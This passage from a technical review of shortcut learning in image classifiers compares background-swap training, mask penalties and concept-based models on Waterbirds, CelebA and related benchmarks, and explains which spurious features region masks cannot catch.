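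A network that lost confidence whenever part of the image was blank would score well on the removal test with any map. But it would also regain confidence slowly on the insertion test, so sensitivity to blank areas can't by itself explain why CAMAL did better on both. The result is reasonable evidence that CAMAL's maps pick out influential pixels. Because those maps mostly cover the object, the result is also some evidence that the networks use the object.

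The tests don't show whether the networks ignore the background. In the table of edits, deleting the most important part gives the same 50% for the classifier that relies only on the bird and the one that relies only on the water. If bird and water each fill half the picture and confidence changes evenly during removal, the area under the removal curve is 0.61 for both. The classifier with weights of 2 and 1 has an area of 0.73, so it scores worse than the one that never uses the bird. Removal and insertion measure how accurately a map shows what the classifier relies on, even if that is the background. To find out whether CAMAL reduces reliance on the background, Hundal and colleagues would have to replace the background, which they don't do.

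### What does a blank region mean to a network?

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited images don't look like the ones the network learned from. If the network's confidence drops after a researcher blacks out the bird, it may have lost its evidence, which would support the map, or it may be reacting to a strange black shape, which wouldn't.

The shape of a hole can also reveal the class of the missing object, since a dog-shaped hole still looks like a dog. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes was right on 55.8% of images in which a black hole had the exact outline of the missing object. When a black rectangle covered the object instead, accuracy fell to 34.0%, though part of this difference may come from the background that the rectangle also hides. Filling the rectangle with strips of background instead of black raised accuracy by almost ten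 percentage points, to 43.6%.

Even a rectangle can reveal information about an object's class, since typical object sizes differ between classes. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black, with no informative backgrounds, still scored about 23% on images without objects, compared with 11% for guessing.

Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- **Shuffled pixels**, as in ActDiff, preserve the region's colours, but the scrambled patch is easy to spot.
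- **Realistic fills** replace a missing bird with plausible water. Xiao and colleagues avoided image generators because these bring in associations of their own. Asked to repair a flower, a generator might add an insect, which is a problem if the missing object was an insect.
- **Training with missing regions** makes holes familiar, so a later drop in confidence is less likely to be surprise. But the test then describes a network with different training, and that network may have learned to treat the hole itself as a clue.

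Xiao and colleagues' control works with any of these. It measures the difference between applying an operation with and without a change in the relevant information. For background swaps, that means pasting the bird onto another lake as well as onto a forest. For a removal test, it means also deleting the same number of pixels in random order and testing the same network on those images. The images are still unnatural, but these controls remove much of the effect of that on the result.

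### Edited images as training data

If a classifier fails these tests, a developer can add the edited images to its training set. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, do this with two kinds of edit. One keeps the object, changes the background and keeps the label. The other removes the object and teaches the network that the old label no longer applies, with the loss

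$$-\log(1-p_y),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the original label. The loss is large if the network still says "waterbird" with confidence when only the lake is left. ActDiff also compares a picture with an altered copy, but it compares the network's features, while Chang and colleagues supervise its answers.

For ImageNet images, they removed the object's whole bounding box, because a hole in the shape of the object would reveal what had been there. They tested several ways of filling the hole on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on test images whose background matches the bird and on images with the backgrounds flipped.

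| Added to ordinary training | Matching | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Penalty on gradients outside the mask | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Bird removed, shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Bird removed, random noise | 98.1% | 73.2% |
| Bird removed, background tiles | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| Bird removed, plain grey | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| Bird removed, generated fill | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Bird kept, background replaced by noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
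| Generated fill and noise backgrounds | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| The same, with the gradient penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% |

(These figures pool landbirds and waterbirds, so they aren't worst-group accuracies.)

The choice of fill matters a great deal. The generated fill gained 9.5 points on flipped backgrounds, while shuffled pixels did worse than no edit, probably because the network learned to recognize the scrambled patch and predict "not a waterbird" whenever it appeared. It could then satisfy the new loss while still using the lake in every normal picture. The missing-pixel problem therefore affects training as well as testing.

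In the same experiment, training on edited images worked much better on Waterbirds than a mask penalty. The results also show again that the map is a poor guide to accuracy. Chang and colleagues scored how well each network's map separated bird pixels from background pixels on the flipped images. The network trained with the strongest penalty had the best map score, 57.7, and an accuracy of 72.4%, below that of ordinary training. The network trained on images with the bird replaced by a generated fill reached 85.6% accuracy with a map score of only 48.4.

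On the nine ImageNet classes, they measured reliance on the background more directly by pasting each object onto a background from the next class on the list and recording how much the probability of the background's class rose. Among the networks trained with a single kind of edit, the one trained on shuffled backgrounds was the most accurate on these images, at 53.3% compared with 47.5% for ordinary training. But the network trained on images with the object removed was less affected by the background, so the two networks rank differently on accuracy and reliance. Training on shuffled backgrounds had also raised accuracy on unedited photographs, so part of its benefit came from better recognition of the objects.

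The gains were smaller on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, a more natural setting. At camera locations that weren't in the training set, the AUC was 70.2 with ordinary training and 72.2 with the gradient penalty. No single kind of edit beat the penalty, but the best combination, which added images with the animal removed, reached 74.0.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Chang and colleagues need a mask or box for every image they edit, but Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, need labels for only a few hundred images. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images, about 6% of the training set, by marking which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours.

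Their method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network on these labels to find the birds in all the other training images. It applies a strict threshold when cutting out a bird, so that the cutout includes little of the lake, and a looser one when removing the bird from the background, so that no part of it remains. An image generator fills the resulting holes. During training, the program picks a bird, rotates, resizes and moves it, and pastes it onto a background drawn equally often from each class.

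This supplies the counterexamples that reweighting methods such as AFR lack on fully confounded data. In the new images, water appears behind landbirds about as often as behind waterbirds, so the background no longer predicts the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 over five runs, first with the usual 5% of counterexamples and then with none.

| Method | With counterexamples | Without |
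|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 ± 3.3 | 33.4 ± 4.4 |
| AFR | 78.6 ± 3.7 | 22.2 ± 3.3 |
| Chang and colleagues, with full masks | 85.7 ± 2.3 | 79.1 ± 3.2 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.4 |

Removing all the counterexamples lowered AutoBackSwap's score by less than one point. Its 92.2% is also above the 84.8% that R4RR reached on Waterbirds-100 with the same type of network, but the training sets differ slightly, and Roder and Schweighofer don't test any method that penalizes a map. Their baselines may be weak, since AFR had reached 90.4% with counterexamples in Yang's experiments. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned the settings for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds validation images, then reused those settings for the version without counterexamples.

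Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto scenery, so AutoBackSwap trains on almost exactly the edit that the benchmark tests. Chang and colleagues left random background swaps out of their ImageNet comparison because they considered training on the tested edit an unfair advantage. This concern applies less to Roder and Schweighofer's other datasets, because an image generator produced each picture as a whole. On pictures of four kinds of vehicle whose surroundings changed between training and test, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the hardest version of a dog-breed benchmark, it rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, slightly less than with Chang and colleagues' method.

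Filling the hole with the average colour of the background, instead of using the generator, lowered the score on Waterbirds by only about two points. The apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues' results comes from a difference in how the patch relates to the label. In their images without an object, a visible patch always means that the old label is wrong, whereas in AutoBackSwap's images a patch can appear behind either kind of bird, so it doesn't help to predict the label.

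Errors in the masks mattered more. Accuracy fell only slightly when the masks included too much background around the bird, but it fell sharply when they included only squares that lay entirely inside the bird. The smaller masks presumably left wings and tails in the backgrounds, so a new image could show a sparrow next to parts of a gull.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP and 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3. It was 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that generates reasoning before its answer, which was still lower than the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 trained with counterexamples. All three models did better on each of the six versions of the dog-breed benchmark, where Qwen3-VL's worst-group accuracy ranged from 72.8% to 85.7%.

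Qwen3-VL performed significantly worse without the prompt instruction to ignore the background, which suggests that the background influenced its answers. But an untrained model can also score low because it can't identify which species count as waterbirds. Showing it the same bird on a lake and in a forest would separate the two explanations, because a model that can't classify the species would make the same mistake on both.

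## Which wrong reasons can a region mask not catch?

Region masks separate evidence by position, and so do the edits that use them, such as background swaps. Suppose that mask training worked perfectly and the classifier's output depended only on pixels inside the mask $M$:

$$f(x) = g(x\odot M).$$

A classifier that uses the right region may not use the right feature, because the function $g$ could still be almost anything. It could respond to the shape of a bird's bill, to the camera's colour cast or to how much of the picture the bird fills. In each case the map would be faithful and fall on the bird, and swapping the background would not change the classifier's answer.

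Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, distinguish spurious parts of an image, such as the lake behind a bird, from spurious attributes of the object itself, such as the colour of handwritten digits when colour correlates with the label. All the coloured pixels belong to the digit, so a mask over the digit marks the shortcut as relevant. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for GALS. It can't help a classifier estimate people's ages if age correlates with race in the training photographs, because both show in the same pixels.

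### Texture, colour and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known claim about shortcuts on the object itself. A common test for this bias uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. If a network labels the picture "elephant", texture has outweighed shape. A mask over the animal includes both cues, so training with it does not push the network towards either one.

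A forced choice between shape and texture shows only which cue is stronger. A network with weights of 2 on shape and 3 on texture gives the same answer as one with weights of 0 and 3. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore suppress shape, texture and colour in a controlled way and measure how much people and networks depend on each. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods and architectures substantially reduce this reliance.

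Even if this settles which cue networks prefer, the cue they should use depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, while medical models emphasize colour. Texture is presumably good evidence for a wheat field seen from above and poor evidence for a cat. Someone who knows the task has to judge which cue is appropriate, and a region mask can't record that judgement.

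Even a network that uses only the bird in an image can do badly on unusual backgrounds. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dataset in which landbirds over water are often in flight, and therefore smaller and in a different pose. A classifier that learned what perched landbirds look like would fail on the flying ones. Its worst-group accuracy would be low, and a region mask could not correct this because the classifier already ignores the water.

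### Scanner settings and missing objects

Some shortcuts cover the whole image. Suppose that most pneumonia patients in a training set come from one hospital, whose X-ray machine produces 10% more contrast. Differences between neighbouring pixels are then 10% larger throughout the image, including the lungs. With a lung mask, the penalty discourages the network from using the contrast outside the lungs, but the network can still recognize the machine from the thousands of pixels inside them.

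In Viviano and colleagues' task with two hospital collections, the circular mask could exclude the edges of the film but not a difference that ran through the whole picture. GradMask improved the saliency maps in this task much more than the AUC. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization "may not always be spatially defined". A scanner signal inside the chest region would explain the result, but so would differences between the two hospitals' patients, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

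Swapping the background wouldn't reveal that a classifier relies on image contrast, because the object carries that signal too. A researcher would have to change the contrast of the whole image and record the output. A developer could also vary the contrast at random during training, so that it no longer identifies the hospital. Both steps require someone to suspect contrast already.

A classifier can also use the absence of something as evidence. Suppose technicians put a marker on the films of sick patients. A network might then predict "healthy" because it finds no marker, and a healthy patient's film contains nothing for a map to highlight. *What is Missing?* (2026) demonstrates that biases can arise this way and that standard explanation methods struggle to show them. One remedy it proposes is to also compute maps for the other classes. On a sick patient's film, a map for "healthy" could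 show the marker as evidence against that label. CAMAL trains only on the map for the true label, so if the marker lowered the score for "healthy" without raising the score for "sick", CAMAL's loss wouldn't detect it on either kind of film.

### Hair colour and gender

In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, a common task is to decide whether a person has blond hair. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) reports that only 0.85% of the 162,770 training images, or about 1,400, show blond men. A network can therefore treat "man" as evidence for "not blond". ("Man" and "woman" here are labels that annotators gave to people's appearance.)

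A mask over the hair would catch some of this. *ViG-Bias* (2024) treats the hair as the relevant region and the face as the spurious one. In images that contradict the usual pairing of hair colour and gender, Grad-CAM maps overlapped significantly more with the face. A penalty on the face would discourage the network from using it.

But the hair also carries information about gender. *DDB* (2025) points out that blond hair in CelebA is more often long and wavy, and Noohdani and colleagues found that hair volume also correlates with the label. A network could look only at the hair and answer "not blond" because the hair is short.

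Noohdani and colleagues' method, DaC, shows how this limits a region-based approach. It uses an ordinary network's attribution map to divide each image into a predictive part and the rest. It then combines the part it treats as relevant with the rest of an image from the other class, and retrains the network's last layer on the combined images. On Waterbirds, this puts a landbird in front of a lake. On CelebA, it can combine one person's hair with another person's face, but the hair keeps its length and volume. The table compares the worst-group accuracies of DaC and DFR, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.

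| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| DaC | 92.3% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 88.3% |

DaC matched or beat DFR on the two datasets where the shortcut was in the surroundings, but fell 6.4 points behind on CelebA. We would expect this if part of the CelebA shortcut is in the hair, because DFR balances men and women, which weakens every cue to gender, wherever it is. DFR also trains on group labels, which DaC uses only to choose its settings, but this advantage didn't put DFR ahead on the other two datasets. DaC still gained 40 points on CelebA, so separating regions helped even where it couldn't remove the whole shortcut.

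*DDB* generates pictures that break the pattern in hair, such as people with short, straight blond hair. This works like swapping backgrounds, but the developer has to know which attribute to change, and the image generator has to change it without altering anything else that matters.

### Two features in the same place

Attribution maps have the same limitation as masks. Serianni and colleagues note that a map contains only spatial information and nothing about shape, colour or texture. They compare the maps for two attributes of the same face with a score that works for any pair of maps. If $P$ and $Q$ are the maps, each divided by its sum, the score is

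$$\frac{\sum_{ij}P_{ij}Q_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{P_{ij}+Q_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}.$$

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Two networks that rely on the same cells get a score of 1 even if one uses colour and the other uses shape.

This caused a false alarm with eyeglasses. The predictions for "eyeglasses" and "male" were only weakly correlated (0.26), but their maps scored 0.86. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained separate gender classifiers on faces with and without glasses. On faces with glasses, the gender map moved mainly to the mouth. The original gender classifier had apparently used the eyes, which glasses cover, so the two attributes' maps overlapped even though the predictions relied on different features.

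The same caution applies to their finding about blond hair. They varied how strongly hair and gender were correlated in the training set. For wavy hair, the overlap with the gender map rose and fell with that correlation, but for blond hair it stayed about the same. They suggest that a hidden confounder links blond hair to gender, so methods that rebalance the data might struggle. However, DFR's rise from 41.7% to 88.3% suggests that rebalancing works quite well. A simpler explanation for the constant overlap is that gender classifiers also use hair, for its length, while the blond-hair classifier uses its colour.

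Serianni and colleagues also compared alignment with accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, as the share of matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% and the map's score against the bird mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Across 17 CelebA attributes, the two measures were not strongly correlated. Waterbirds is an unusually easy case for masks because its shortcut is in the background.

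*SpurLens* (2025) tested the vision-language model Qwen2-VL on whether people in CelebA pictures were blond. The model was right for 96.6% of blond men but only 74.8% of women labelled non-blond. It may have associated women with blond hair, but CelebA's labels are noisy, and people couldn't agree on the hair colour in many of the disputed pictures.

### Outlines that reveal the class

An outline can be a shortcut even if nothing inside it is. If somebody painted all the hair in CelebA the same grey, its length would still be visible. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) suggests that gender classifiers use this cue. IBM's Watson classifier correctly labelled 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but 75% of those with short hair. (A classifier that received no information about hair also had unequal accuracy, so hair length can't be the whole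 explanation.)

The problem is worse when a method feeds masked images to the network. If a developer blacked out everything outside the lesion masks in Hundal and colleagues' breast ultrasound images, every normal image would be black. A network could identify all of them without learning anything about healthy tissue, and it would be useless in a clinic where nobody had drawn the masks. Penalties on maps avoid this leak because the mask is never applied to the image, but training on shuffled backgrounds still reveals the mask's outline at the border between the intact object and the scrambled pixels.

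### Masks that forbid useful evidence

A mask can also rule out evidence that a good classifier needs. Suppose that two kinds of bird differ only in their plumage, which is pale ($s=1$) or dark ($s=-1$), and that the light in each photograph adds a random amount $h$ to every pixel. A pixel on the bird and a pixel on the background then have the values

$$p = s + h, \qquad q = h.$$

If $h$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a classifier that uses only the bird pixel is right 84% of the time. One that uses only the background pixel does no better than guessing. But a classifier that uses both is always right, because $p - q = s$. It removes the effect of lighting by subtracting the background pixel, much as a person judges whether a bird is white by comparing it with its surroundings.

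If a mask penalty stopped this classifier from using the background pixel, its accuracy would fall by 16 points. Yet the standard tests would flag that pixel as a shortcut, because a gradient map would give both pixels equal weight and replacing the background with a brighter one could change the answer. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly notes that a network may use uninformative pixels to subtract a watermark from an image, and that attribution maps alone can't distinguish this from shortcut learning. A classifier that corrects for lighting would also do worse on Waterbirds, because the birds and backgrounds in that dataset come from different photographs with different light.

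Context also helps when an object is small, hidden or ambiguous. GALS uses a soft penalty instead of deleting the background, so the classifier can still use some harmless context, according to Petryk and colleagues. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless context from harmful context. When the bird is hard to see, a strong shortcut lowers the classification loss on the training images more than a weak but legitimate clue does, so that reduction is more likely to outweigh the penalty.

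### Is habitat a wrong reason?

Whether habitat is a wrong reason for naming a bird depends partly on how the task is defined. One view is that the label names the animal, so a duck in a car park should still be labelled a duck. The other is that habitat is real evidence, which birdwatchers use all the time, and that a classifier loses information by ignoring it.

Both views can be right for different uses. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and, as in Waterbirds-95, 95% of birds are in their usual habitat during training. The background then favours one label by 19 to 1. A clearly visible bird that favours its label by 100 to 1 outweighs either background. If the bird is a distant blur that favours the right label two times out of three (2 to 1), the background determines the prediction. On such blurred images, a classifier that combines the two kinds of evidence this way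 is right whenever the habitat matches the bird, while one that uses only the bird is right 67% of the time.

| Birds in their usual habitat, where the model is used | Bird and background | Bird only |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 67% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |

So habitat helps with blurred birds if more than two thirds of them are in the habitat the model associates with their species. Petryk and colleagues focus on cases where the bias in the training data is absent at test time, and in those cases using the background does harm. The same trade-off appeared in Chefer and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers, which lost a little accuracy on ordinary photographs and gained more on misleading ones.

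Whether a classifier should use the background depends on its purpose as well as its accuracy. An app for visitors to a wetland reserve could reasonably use the reeds to help identify a bird. But this would be unsuitable for a survey of whether waterbirds are moving into cities, because the classifier would tend to mislabel waterbirds in cities, and the survey's records would exaggerate the link between species and habitat.

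One way to satisfy both sides is to train the classifier on the bird alone and add the habitat afterwards as a separate term:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{water}\mid b,h)}{P(\text{land}\mid b,h)} = \log\frac{P(b\mid\text{water})}{P(b\mid\text{land})} + \log\frac{P(\text{water}\mid h)}{P(\text{land}\mid h)},$$

where "water" and "land" are the two types of bird, $b$ is the bird's appearance and $h$ now stands for the habitat. Users could then change the second term for a new place or leave it out. The formula assumes that birds of the same type look alike in every habitat, which fails if, say, landbirds over water are usually in flight.

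### Finer masks and named concepts

A smaller mask can exclude some of the shortcuts inside a larger one. For faces, CelebAMask-HQ, a 30,000-image subset of CelebA, already has separate masks for 19 components such as hair, nose and hats. A part mask can exclude a hat that a mask over the whole head would include. But the developer has to know which parts matter, those parts have to be visible, and the network's map has to be fine enough to separate them. On a 7 by 7 grid, a small bird's bill and eye may share a cell. A part mask can also still contain shortcuts, as the hair mask does with hair length and waviness.

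Another approach is to supervise *what* the network recognizes. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "long bill", and then computes the label from those scores. An expert can check whether the concepts are the right ones, which is impossible with a region mask. The approach assumes that the list of concepts is complete enough and that each score measures the concept it is named after. A network could learn to give "webbed feet" a high score whenever the image contains water, so each concept score could still be right for the wrong reasons.

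*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies a related idea to unwanted concepts, such as pacemakers in chest X-rays or rulers beside skin lesions. It can represent a bias as a direction in the network's features and score each image for how strongly the bias is present. It marks where the bias appears in the image only if the bias has a location, so in principle it can also represent a bias without one. But somebody first has to find examples of the bias, and a single direction has to capture it. A single direction is less likely to capture gender in CelebA, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as a combination of many simpler features. That study found that attribution maps for this shortcut didn't form clear clusters.

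SEG-MIL-CBM, the model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, combines concepts with regions. CLIP picks concepts that fit the image, a detector called GroundingDINO draws boxes around them, and the segmentation model SAM turns the boxes into outlines. A network then processes each cut-out segment separately and scores its concepts. From these it computes a score $g_{i,y}$ for segment $i$ and class $y$, and the image's score is a weighted sum:

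$$S_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,g_{i,y}, \qquad \sum_i\alpha_{i,y} = 1.$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ come from a small attention network. The network processes each segment separately, so information about the lake can't leak into the bird's features the way it could in the earlier example with the bird's cells. But the lake can still affect the bird's contribution because the weights add up to 1, so giving a lake segment more weight leaves less for the bird.

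The next table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and on Pawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which 90% of each class has the same background, either snow or jungle. The two older concept models score the image as a whole.

| Model | Waterbirds | Pawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Label-Free-CBM | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0% | 87.4% |
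| Group DRO | 86.0% | 86.7% |

Naming concepts without locating them did not help, and on Pawrious it made the problem much worse. SEG-MIL-CBM did better on both datasets, though its gain on Pawrious is more convincing than its gain on Waterbirds. The 12-point gain on Waterbirds is measured against a baseline of 60.0%, which Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. In Yang's and in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, ordinary ResNet-50s did about as well as SEG-MIL-CBM, so it may have no advantage over a well-tuned ordinary network on Waterbirds.

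The model's added robustness doesn't seem to come from the concepts. In a separate set of three runs, the full model scored 71.3% in the worst group of Waterbirds. Without the loss that ties the concept scores to CLIP's, it scored 72.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. Treating the whole image as one segment lowered the score to 68.7%, and giving all segments equal weight lowered it to 66.5%. The concept names are also only loosely accurate. In a test against human annotations of bird attributes, the model's concept ranking scored 18.4 out of 100, compared with 17.1 for a simpler way of attaching names to the segments and 11.2 for a random order.

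SEG-MIL-CBM works best when the shortcut and the object fall into different segments, and it depends on three other models to separate them. A cut-out bird still has its texture, outline and the camera's colour cast, which can also be shortcuts. Only the concept scores could exclude these, and the Waterbirds experiments don't test whether they do.
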